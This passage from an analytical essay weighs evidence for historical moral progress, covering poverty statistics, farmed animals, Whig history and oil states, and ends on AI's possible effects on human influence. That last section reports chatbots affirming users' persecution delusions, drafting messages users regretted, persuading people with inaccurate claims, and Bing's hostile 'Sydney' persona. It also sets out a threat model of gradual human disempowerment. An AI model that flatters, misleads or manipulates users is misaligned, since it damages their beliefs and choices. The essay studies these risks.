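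The economist Amartya Sen has similarly observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. A famine in Bengal killed two to three million people in 1943, under British rule. India has had nothing comparable since independence in 1947, even in severe droughts, probably because voters and newspapers punish governments that let people starve. But a free press is less effective against familiar problems such as ordinary hunger and disease. Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out in 1989 that these were killing nearly four million more Indians each year than would have died at China's death rates.

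These disasters don't refute the tracking claim outright, because it concerns the long run. A defender could treat the Great Leap as a terrible experiment that China eventually abandoned. The peasants who starved were carriers of the culture and could see within months that the policy was failing, but they couldn't drop it, leave, or replace the people in charge. Failure improves a culture only if the people who suffer from it can change what happens next, so the tracking claim needs to include that condition.

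Defenders of the claim that culture serves human interests also can't save it by counting only the people who did well. Enslaved Jamaicans lived and worked under British rules all their lives. If they don't count as members of the culture, the claim may be true, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who might end up in a similar position.

### Cheap meat

Farm animals are different because they don't carry human culture. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals each year, including over 70 billion chickens and about 1.5 billion pigs, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The total is about ten times what it was in 1961, while the human population has grown less than threefold.

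Science and commerce made this growth possible. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised modern chickens alongside a breed preserved since 1957, on the same feed. At eight weeks, the modern birds weighed 4.2 kilograms and the old breed weighed 0.9. Growing this fast can cripple a bird. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that more than a quarter of the chickens they examined in British flocks walked badly at about 40 days old, and about 3 per cent could hardly walk.

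Cheap meat serves many human interests, especially those of poorer families who could once rarely afford it. Intensive farming also harms people, because it uses a large share of the world's antibiotics and so helps bacteria become resistant. But if people gain overall, farming would be a success by the standard of the tracking claim, because customers judged the product, bought more of it and ate better. It could still be a moral catastrophe, so evidence of rising human welfare can't establish moral progress.

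How wrong it is to raise and kill animals for food depends on how much animals matter morally, but so many are killed that even a low estimate would make the wrong enormous. Williams points out that Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. For the world's chickens, a weight of one seventy-thousandth would give the same result. Many people reject adding up deaths this way, and may think that no number of chicken deaths could equal one murder. They might still object to making billions of animals live in pain.

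Societies have reformed their own treatment of farmed animals without pressure from the animals. The European Union, for instance, banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. That supports the idea that concern can spread to creatures that have no power to demand it. But the number of animals killed has kept rising, and such reforms are easiest when they add little to the price of eggs.

### Are we part of one now?

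*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, an essay that borrows Williams's title, describes factory farming as one such catastrophe. Williams argues that even someone who rejects every familiar example should think their society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it.

Williams argues partly by induction. Nearly every past society enslaved, persecuted or tortured people, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were decent. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice but still crucified people. We are also confident in our values, and Williams thinks it would be naive to assume we are the first generation to get everything right.

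The argument is plausible, but Williams admits that he is no historian, and many past wrongs were less hidden than he suggests. Enslaved people always knew that slavery harmed them, and most Britons thought it immoral decades before they campaigned against it. A modern society in which victims can speak, vote and sue may therefore have fewer undiscovered wrongs of that kind. Those who can't complain, such as animals and people not yet born, have less protection.

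Williams also offers an argument from the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as abortion, imprisonment or neglect of the world's poor, is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is only about 46 per cent (0.95¹⁵). But the answer depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related:

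| Relation between the 15 possible mistakes | Chance that at least one is real |
|---|---|
| All stand or fall together | 5% |
| Three independent groups of five, each standing or falling together | 14% |
| All independent | 54% |
| No two can both be real | 75% |

Several of the mistakes probably do share a cause. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that failing to help is less serious than doing harm may be wrong about both poverty and foreign wars. Williams replies that other mistakes exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks that 15 possible mistakes is too few and that a 5 per cent chance of each is often too low. The exact figure means little, but he makes a strong case that confidence in each of our practices doesn't justify equal confidence in all of them together.

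Williams's remedy is to learn faster and to keep society flexible enough to change. He is willing to consider "war-scale" sacrifices for this, including less privacy and less medical care for the old and dying. That part of his advice is dangerous, because the leaders of the Great Leap also demanded sacrifices to speed up progress. Williams accepts that such measures might later need to be reversed.

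His advice on flexibility carries less risk. He recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. As a warning, he cites a constitutional amendment that the US Congress passed in 1861, hoping to avoid civil war. It would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it.

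## Does the story of progress depend on which facts are chosen?

Someone who judged the past three centuries by child deaths would call them a triumph, but would call them a disaster after looking at the lives of chickens instead. A long list of improvements proves little by itself if people can get either answer by choosing what to measure.

### Butterfield's complaint

The Whigs were the English party that stood for Parliament and Protestantism. Many nineteenth-century historians wrote as if the whole past had been leading up to the Whigs' victory, and the historian Herbert Butterfield named this habit Whig history.

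Butterfield (1931) uses Martin Luther as an example in *The Whig Interpretation of History*. A historian who values religious liberty sees that Luther defied the pope, and traces modern freedom back to him. The historian then sorts everyone else in the sixteenth century into friends and enemies of progress, collects the passages in which Luther sounds modern, and leaves out the rest as unimportant. The finished book seems to show progress toward liberty because of what the historian chose to include. Butterfield's criticism is that the historian organises the past around an assumption without noticing, then treats the result as "the voice of history".

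Butterfield thought this also led historians to misunderstand causes. Some of the modern world came out of clashes between parties who would both have hated the result. He didn't deny that things improve, and wrote of "how crooked and perverse the ways of progress are". As the American Historical Association (2012) points out, he cited none of the historians he was criticising, so readers couldn't easily check whether they deserved it. But the error is a real one, and people can make it with statistics as well as with quotations:

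1. They can pick indicators that rose. If twenty indicators move up or down at random, about ten will rise, and a book about those ten would look convincing.
2. They can start the story near a low point, or tell it about places that did well.
3. They can judge the past by the values that won.

Poverty is a good case for studying the first two problems, because hardly anyone thinks hunger is good.

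### Two centuries of poverty

In January 2019, Bill Gates shared a chart in which extreme poverty fell from 94 per cent of the world's people in 1820 to 10 per cent. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, had drawn it, and Pinker had used a similar one. *Is the world really getting poorer* (2019) recounts how the anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked the chart in the Guardian.

The chart counts people living on less than $1.90 a day, adjusted for inflation and the local cost of living. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2023) explains that the figures after 1981 come from household surveys, while earlier ones are reconstructions from GDP and inequality. Hickel's main objection is that GDP leaves out much of what people once got without buying it.

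Suppose a family grows and gathers food and fuel worth 80 units a year and earns another 20 in money. A landlord then fences off the land, and the family has to live on wages of 60. Anyone who counts only money will think the family's income has tripled, when its total income has fallen by two-fifths. Historians try to include home-grown food in GDP, so the actual error is smaller, but few people recorded what villagers took from forests and commons.

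Gapminder's *Extreme Poverty* accepts that nobody can know the historical levels exactly, but argues that the decline is reliable if the errors stay roughly the same over time. That is a reasonable defence against random mistakes, but it doesn't work here because this error shrinks as families move from the land into wage work, which looks like growth in the data.

*Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2023) looks at wages, heights and deaths in five world regions since about 1500. Sullivan and Hickel checked whether an unskilled city labourer who worked 250 days a year could feed, clothe and warm a family of four. Usually he could, so they doubt that the share of people in extreme poverty was ever as high as 90 per cent. They also found that conditions got worse as each region joined the capitalist world economy. Western Europe had 16 years with famine in the fifteenth century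 and 61 in the seventeenth. Wages in its richest parts did not pass their fifteenth-century level until the 1880s.

Sullivan and Hickel's starting point favours their conclusion, much as 1820 may favour Pinker's. Europe was short of workers in the fifteenth century because plague had killed perhaps a third to a half of the population. Wages would probably have fallen as the population recovered, whatever the economic system. Their sixteenth-century heights come only from Germany and Poland, and most people in the past were peasants, not city labourers. Their results also depend on the figure of 250 working days, because a wage that covers 1.2 times a family's needs over 250 days covers only 0.96 times its needs over 200. They acknowledge several of these limits and rely on the agreement between their three measures. That agreement makes it likely that many people's lives got worse before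 they got better, but it is weaker evidence that capitalism was the cause.

### One method, two Britains

Allen proposed a better poverty line. He works out the cheapest diet that would keep a person adequately nourished at local prices, then adds a little for housing, clothes and heating. The economic historian Michail Moatsos extended this approach to almost every country. Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, estimates that 76 per cent of people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10 per cent in 2018. The $1.90 line gives 79 per cent for 1820, so for the world as a whole the new method changes little. For single countries, the choice of data can change everything:

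| Place and measure | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| England, basic needs (Allen) | 5–10% in 1688 | None by the 19th century |
| United Kingdom, basic needs (Moatsos) | 80% in 1820 | 32% in 1900 |
| India, basic needs (Allen) | 23% in 1810 | Over 50% in the 1980s |
| India, basic needs (Moatsos) | 65% in 1820 | 49% in 1980 |
| China, $1.90 a day | 66% in 1990 | 19% in 2005 |
| China, basic needs at official prices | 0.2% in 1990 | 24% in 2005 |

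Allen used social tables, which list a society's classes and what each earned. Moatsos inferred the incomes of the poor from GDP and a measure of inequality, and his British poverty line was nearly $5 a day. He gives his 1820 data for every region the lowest of four quality grades. Allen's evidence for England is more direct, so it is hard to believe that four in five Britons were extremely poor in 1820. Allen's figure for India is less secure because it comes from surveys of a single region, Bihar. If it is roughly right for the whole country, extreme poverty in India more than doubled, mostly under British rule, and did not return to its 1810 level until about 2010.

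The Chinese poverty figures depend on whether people could buy food at the official price. Suppose a family earns 100 a month and its basic needs cost 60 at official prices or 150 on the open market. The family isn't poor if the state shops have everything, but if they have only half, it needs 30 + 75 = 105 and is poor. Moatsos doubted that the goods were always there in 1990. Sullivan and Hickel reply that research on China's socialist system shows it generally did supply them. Moatsos's own figure for China in 1990, 42 per cent, deserves little trust because it is the average of one estimate near zero and another that must have been above 80.

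China is so large that the treatment of its price data changes the estimated trend in global poverty. By the World Bank's method, 43 per cent of people were extremely poor in 1981, and the rate has since dropped below 10 per cent. Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan (2024), in *New research on global poverty*, took the official Chinese prices at face value and found that it fell by less than six percentage points between 1980 and 2011, to about 17 per cent, while the number of poor people rose from 1.01 to 1.20 billion.

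World averages also don't show where the improvement happened. By Moatsos's estimates, extreme poverty fell from 73 to 21 per cent in Western Europe between 1820 and 1950, but rose from 78 to 82 per cent in East Asia and fell only from 69 to 67 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. So for most Asians, poverty has been falling for about seventy years rather than two centuries. The number of extremely poor people was almost the same in 2018 as in 1820, about 760 million, but the number above the poverty line had grown from roughly 240 million to 6.9 billion.

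The evidence for a large fall in extreme poverty since 1950 is much stronger than the evidence for the story about 1820. Mahler (2026), in the World Bank report *Extreme Poverty*, puts the rate at about 60 per cent in 1950 and 10 per cent today, using a line of $3 a day. Even Hickel, answering critics on the website Resilience, denied ever saying that poor people were getting poorer. But other measures of hardship have recently worsened. UNU-WIDER's *Is poverty really declining again* reports that undernourishment is rising and that the number of people who need humanitarian aid has nearly quadrupled since 2015.

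### What the usual lists leave out

Allen found no sign of extreme poverty in the mid-nineteenth-century United States, even among enslaved people, whose consumption was slightly above the poverty line. A country can therefore have a poverty rate near zero while millions of its people are enslaved. Most collections of progress statistics now cover rights as well as income, health and safety, but they still have large gaps.

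One gap is whether people feel their lives are going well. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans on average seemed no happier in 1970 than in 1946, although incomes had risen a great deal. Perhaps people compare themselves with their neighbours, so nobody feels they are getting ahead when everyone's income rises. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008, with data from many more countries, that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied and that satisfaction has generally risen with economic growth. Easterlin answered that satisfaction rises and falls with booms and slumps, but that its link with growth fades over a decade or more. He and his colleagues found no matching rise in life satisfaction in China between 1990 and 2010, when consumption per person roughly quadrupled.

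The dispute has lasted partly because the expected change in happiness is small. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. At 2 per cent growth a year, income takes 35 years to double, and few countries have surveys that have used the same question and wording for that long. Average happiness scores also don't reflect how long people live. If people rate their lives at 6 out of 10 in two societies, but live to 35 in one and 73 in the other, the averages are the same. If Easterlin is right, the later part of the Great Enrichment did people less good than the income figures suggest, but the fall in child deaths would still be an enormous gain.

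Loneliness could reduce the gain too, but the trend is unclear. Matthew Clark and colleagues reported in 2015 that loneliness had fallen among American students since the late 1970s, but in 2021 Susanne Buecker and colleagues found that it had risen among young adults over a similar period. Nobody has comparable surveys from 1800, when more people lived in crowded households and many had lost a spouse or several children.

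Statistics also leave out peoples whose societies were destroyed. A chart of living standards in the Americas covers only the people alive at each date, so the average can rise as those who lost everything disappear from it. Sullivan and Hickel estimate that the conquest killed over 90 per cent of the Indigenous population, through disease as well as slavery and massacre. Later, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, many of which punished them for speaking their own languages. Counting these peoples would change the conclusion about whose interests were served, because stronger societies displaced their cultures whether or not those cultures had suited the people who lived by them.

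Counting farm animals could reverse the verdict on moral progress but not the one on human welfare, while counting the risk of a very large disaster could reverse both. A 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone would average about eight million deaths a year, more than the 4.9 million children under five who died in 2024, but those deaths wouldn't appear in any chart until the disaster happened. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has about a one in six chance of destroying itself or its future prospects this century, and that natural causes contribute only about one in 10,000. These are personal judgements, and skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 per cent. But if modern technology created most of the risk, the process that lengthened people's lives also put everyone in some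 danger.

### Would random change look like progress?

Better data can't solve the problem of judging the past by the values that won. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) explains why with a simple model in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice*. In the model, a culture's values consist of 26 settings, each between −1 and +1, which drift at random. One culture might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3.

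Suppose each setting moves up or down by 0.1 every decade, with equal probability. If we ignore the limits at either end, a setting's typical distance from its value *n* decades ago is 0.1 × √n.

| Years before the present | Typical gap from present values |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 |

Someone who assumes present values are correct will see four centuries of steady improvement. But a person in 1600 who judged by the values of that time could draw up the same kind of table, ending in 1600, and would see the later change to our values as a long decline.

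Huemer's argument from convergence is a good reply to this simple version. If values wandered at random, a Swede might still see Swedish history as progress, but wouldn't expect Brazilians and Koreans to arrive at similar views about slavery and torture. The strength of this reply depends on how independent the societies were. If ten societies each move at random in one of two directions on an issue, the chance that all go the same way is one in 512. If they form three blocs whose members copy one another, the chance is one in four.

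Huemer also takes convergence as a sign of moral truth. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, responds by looking further back in history. On his reading of the evidence, nomadic foragers everywhere refused to let one man give orders to another. Farming societies then converged on hierarchy, because large societies with rulers and armies destroyed or absorbed the rest. Three thousand years ago, the same reasoning might well have led someone to conclude that people ought to obey kings.

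Cofnas traces the recent movement toward equality to self-interest and power, and adds that one group's success encouraged others. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the new state constitution, which declared all men free and equal, and she sued for her freedom and won. In France, the revolutionaries demanded liberty for men but banned women's political clubs and executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of women's rights. Cofnas asks why people who had recognised a moral truth would fail to apply it to anyone else. Huemer could fairly answer that self-interest often stops people from following an argument to its conclusion. Still, Cofnas's explanation requires only ordinary motives and power, which were certainly present.

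His account also limits what the hindsight argument can show. Freeman didn't need modern values to object to being a slave. Where people resisted a practice at the time because it hurt them, its end is more than a change of taste. The argument is stronger for values like sexual purity or reverence for ancestors, which people may now care about less than their predecessors did.

Schwitzgebel proposes to test whether history is random by following many cultures over centuries. If history has a direction, cultures far from certain values should move toward them and tend to keep them once they get there. Nobody has done this well, and a positive result would not establish the cause, since values may also persist because powerful people defend them, as the long history of hierarchy shows.

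### The opposite mistake

People can think well of present values while thinking poorly of present behaviour. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected surveys going back to 1949 in which Americans said whether people had become more or less honest, kind or good. On 84 per cent of 177 questions, most respondents saw decline. People in at least 60 countries give similar answers.

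Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at answers to questions about the present, such as whether strangers had treated the respondent with respect the day before. If morality had been falling for seventy years, these answers should have got worse, but they hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people hear mostly about bad behaviour, while the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, so the present looks worse than the remembered past. As this explanation predicts, people saw much less decline, or none, when asked about people they knew well or about the years before they were born.

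The surveys can't show that morality stayed the same, because respondents may have raised or lowered their standards. They also mostly concern everyday decency, which could stay the same while laws on slavery or women's rights changed completely. But they are good evidence that a widespread feeling of decline is a poor guide to whether things are getting worse. It deserves no more trust than the feeling that history has been leading up to us.

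### Tests that progress could fail

Naming the indicator in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering one. Around 2000, governments promised to halve the share of people in extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015. The World Bank said the world had met the target by 2010. Hickel and colleagues calculate that on the basic-needs measure, with official Chinese prices, the rate fell from 21.2 per cent to about 12 per cent, just above the 10.6 per cent required. Moatsos's main estimates show that the world met the target. So the people who set a target also need to fix the prices, methods and starting date before they see the result. The governments backdated the start to 1990, which let them count a decade of Chinese growth that had already happened.

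A fair test also has to cover everyone alive at the start, including those who later died or lost their land. It should use standards that people of the time shared, especially those who were harmed. Religious toleration does badly here, because many sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants believed that false teaching sent souls to hell. Peace does better, and Cofnas quotes a New Guinea man who said that since the government arrived, "a man could now eat without looking over his shoulder".

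Child survival is the measure that people in the past would most readily have accepted as progress. Luther and the popes would have agreed on very few such measures, but this would probably have been one of them. Luther lost two daughters, one as a baby and one at thirteen, and was overcome with grief both times. Parents in 1800 would have hoped for their children to survive, and child death rates have since fallen in every country.

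The rule about naming indicators in advance also applies to the future. Mahler calculates that if countries stay on their present paths, extreme poverty will rise from about 10 per cent of the world's people to about 15 per cent by 2050. Anyone who cites falling poverty today as evidence of progress should count such a rise as evidence against progress if it happens.

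## Would the trend survive if AI replaced people in work, government and culture?

Mahler's forecast of rising poverty assumes that countries stay on their present paths, and AI could take them far from those paths. Machines that did most of today's work could make everybody much richer, or leave most people with nothing to sell. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures even if no AI system rebels. Firms, governments and individuals would hand tasks to AI one after another because it did them better or more cheaply.

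### How people could lose their influence

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people a good deal of what they want.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
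4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, as when addictive products make money, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying governments and shaping public opinion.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

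Kulveit and colleagues call these systems only "fairly aligned" with what people want and leave open whether the systems are just, so the slave trade and the great famines don't refute their claim. They add that even the worst past systems relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. The evidence for eventual collapse is weaker, since the Soviet and Chinese communist parties both stayed in power for decades after their famines.

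The economic part of the argument is that people can buy what they want mainly because somebody needs their work, and AI may end that need. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly every mental task, there may be few others to move to. In the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so several good years for workers would not show that the argument is wrong.

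Governments need people to pay taxes, keep order and fight. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can bend a cruel rule. Automating weapons and government offices would remove that check, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed the political side in 2025 with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. By Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud thinks democracy came from competition between countries, not from moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said. The link between conscription and votes for men supports his account, but laws that protect children and disabled people fit it much less well.

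Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to have much more time for protest. A state can tolerate some blocked roads while most people have work to go to, but it might not survive millions of full-time activists, so it would restrict them. Wiblin pointed out the tension in people losing their freedom because they had become so good at making trouble, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because people would no longer need to get to work.

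### Ideas that no longer need people

A harmful idea has so far needed living people to carry it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has limited the damage even an extreme ideology could do, and that AI could remove the limit by producing, selecting and passing on ideas itself.

Suppose a cult has 2,000 members and kills half of them each year, while every 100 members recruit 20 newcomers a year. Membership shrinks by 30 per cent a year, so after ten years fewer than 60 members are left and the cult has killed about 3,200 people. If machines instead recruit 1,000 people a year, however few members are alive, the cult stays at 2,000 members and kills 10,000 people over ten years. It can continue for as long as there is anyone left to recruit.

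The old limit was always loose, as foot-binding and slavery show, and it will still apply to AI for as long as people have to build the chips and run the power stations. Speed is a nearer danger, because societies took years to learn how to handle spam and online propaganda. AI could test thousands of versions of a message and keep the most gripping ones before people learn to distrust any of them. *Memetic Capture* adds that people might not notice such a change, because culture also shapes the wants they would use to judge it.

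Both works give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. *Memetic Capture* overstates the case by treating this as a cultural pattern that AI training spread without human help. People spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, and the harm was small.

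### What each gain depends on

The gains of the past three centuries had different causes, so AI could strengthen some of them and weaken others. The last column of this table is a judgement about what is likely.

| Gain | Best-supported causes | What has to hold | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | Counting what works, germ theory, schooling, public supply of remedies | People can find remedies, and whoever pays for them cares about the sick or answers to them | Better remedies, but less pressure to supply them |
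| Higher incomes | Practical knowledge, skilled workers and cheap energy, then competition for workers | Employers need workers, or people have some other claim on what the economy produces | More output, but lower wages if AI replaces most workers |
| Less murder | Courts, trade and habits of self-control | The state can keep order and gains by doing so | Easier policing, but less protection against the state itself |
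| Abolition of slavery | Revolts, campaigns and political accidents | Victims can resist, and their allies can win power | Less use for forced labour, but weaker strikes and revolts |
| Wider rights | Bargaining over taxes and military service, party competition, courts, sympathetic allies | Rulers need people, or people with power choose to protect others | Less bargaining power, but perhaps more sympathy if life is secure |

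The outlook for rights depends mostly on why people won them. If people won rights because rulers needed them to work, fight and pay taxes, then machines that work, fight and generate tax revenue take away the rulers' reason to respect those rights. But if the security theory is right, and people include outsiders when they feel safe and well fed, AI might help by ending poverty.

Groups without leverage have usually needed allies who had some, though. AI differs from earlier changes because it could reduce everyone's leverage at once, including the allies'. Security would then help the powerless only if the people who still controlled the machines felt secure and chose to be generous, as farm animals already need people to be.

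### Governments that live on oil

Every government so far has needed its people, but some have collected little tax from them. If people win rights partly through their leverage over rulers, rulers funded by oil should concede fewer. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and controlled for its income, its share of Muslims, whether it belonged to the OECD group of rich countries, and its democracy score five years earlier.

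A state as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of the oil. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops didn't. That fits the leverage explanation, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them instead of to the ruler.

Oil reduced democracy most in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of $10 billion a year in new oil exports on a country of 20 million people that previously had no oil. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

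Taxes explained only part of the pattern. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and for military spending by 6 per cent. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but rarely demands for democracy.

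A more serious weakness is that a comparison between countries can easily mistake other differences for the effect of oil. Kuwait, for example, differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that when he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Many of these states had been exporting oil for decades by 1971, so his data contained little change to measure. Haber and Menaldo went back to 1800 so they could follow countries from before they had oil, and they found no general harm. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

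Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Looking at the later years separately, they found that oil did harm democracy. Kristopher Ramsay had reached a similar conclusion in 2011 by using natural disasters in other oil-producing regions, which push up the world price without otherwise affecting an exporter's politics.

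The reply is plausible, because oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. But Andersen and Ross proposed the dividing date after seeing the contrary results, so it deserves less confidence than a prediction would. Oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but there is no good evidence that it has undone an established democracy in a rich country. Norway had free elections long before it had oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

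People can live well without leverage over their rulers. Qatar's citizens have almost no say in government, but they get free health care, and life expectancy there is about 80. Equatorial Guinea's rulers also live on oil, and for years its income per person was among the highest in Africa, yet life expectancy is only in the low sixties. So rulers who don't need their people's taxes may treat them well or badly, and the people have little influence over which.

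Oil states are also a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Qatar's ruler still needs soldiers, officials and more than two million foreign residents, most of whom came to work. An AI-run state might need none of them. But AI might also make medicine or housing cheap for everybody, which oil never did.

### What AI has changed so far

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Duvenaud was a co-author. They asked whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

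| What they counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in talk about software development | Under 1% |

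In some of the worst cases, the chatbot agreed with people who thought spies or criminal networks were persecuting them. In others, it wrote personal messages that users sent and later regretted, saying things like "it wasn't me". At a rate of 0.076 per cent, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues had Claude do the rating. On a four-level scale, its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard. They probably missed many real harms, because few people return to a chat to say they regret its advice. But they had no comparison with advice from friends, fortune-tellers or websites, so we can't tell whether these users would have done better without the chatbot. The risky patterns became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late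 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this was because the models changed or because the people leaving feedback did.

Users rated the riskier conversations higher than average. That matters for the tracking claim because companies train their models on such ratings. This training is a form of subjective selection in which people judge a conversation as soon as it ends, long before they can know whether it did them good. But none of this measures whether people as a whole are losing influence over the economy or the state.

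Persuasion is closer to the cultural part of the argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), nearly 7,000 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted these ratings by about 8 points, and AI shifted them by about 13. Letting the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

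The AI won largely by saying more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

In another experiment, professional canvassers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people gave 6.6 pence more when a canvasser asked them than after an unrelated chat, and 21.3 pence more when the AI asked. So AI can persuade people to act, at least when the stakes are small.

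Most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. People also chose the causes and wrote the AI's instructions, so the experiments show how much influence AI could give to whoever runs it. A culture that ran without people would be a much bigger change.

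AI already writes a lot of what appears online, though the amount varies between sites. Zhen Sun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the AI-written share of posts on Medium and Quora had risen from about 2 per cent in January 2022 to more than 37 per cent in October 2024, when it was only about 2.5 per cent on Reddit. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so people probably wrote some of the posts counted as AI-written. Even a correct count wouldn't show who had decided what the posts should say.

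Early evidence on jobs is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours by 2024. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about what happens next. In American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed ones. But a gap among young workers in some occupations is far from an economy that doesn't need workers. A long fall in labour's share of income, to well below 60 per cent, would be much better evidence for the prediction.

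### Could people keep enough control?

Wiblin's objection to Duvenaud was that people wouldn't need wages if they owned all the AI systems, because the profits would flow to them and should make them richer than ever. They could also keep steering the economy through what they bought. Duvenaud thought it was worth trying to guarantee people this income, but he doubted that ownership would protect them forever. His example was the English aristocracy. Aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. As far as he understands, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

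The aristocrats' fate is reassuring in some ways. They lost most of their political power, but the law still protected their property, and their descendants got anaesthetics and antibiotics along with everyone else. A group can therefore lose relative power and still live better, and the tracking claim requires no more than that. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, medicine and clean water as they did, whereas machines need none of these. Most people also own far less than the aristocrats did. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, so ownership would protect them only if it were shared more widely first.

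Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder loss of influence to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and wider audiences than before, but they live in states that other people run. The comparison leaves out the conquest that took those peoples' power and killed most of their ancestors.

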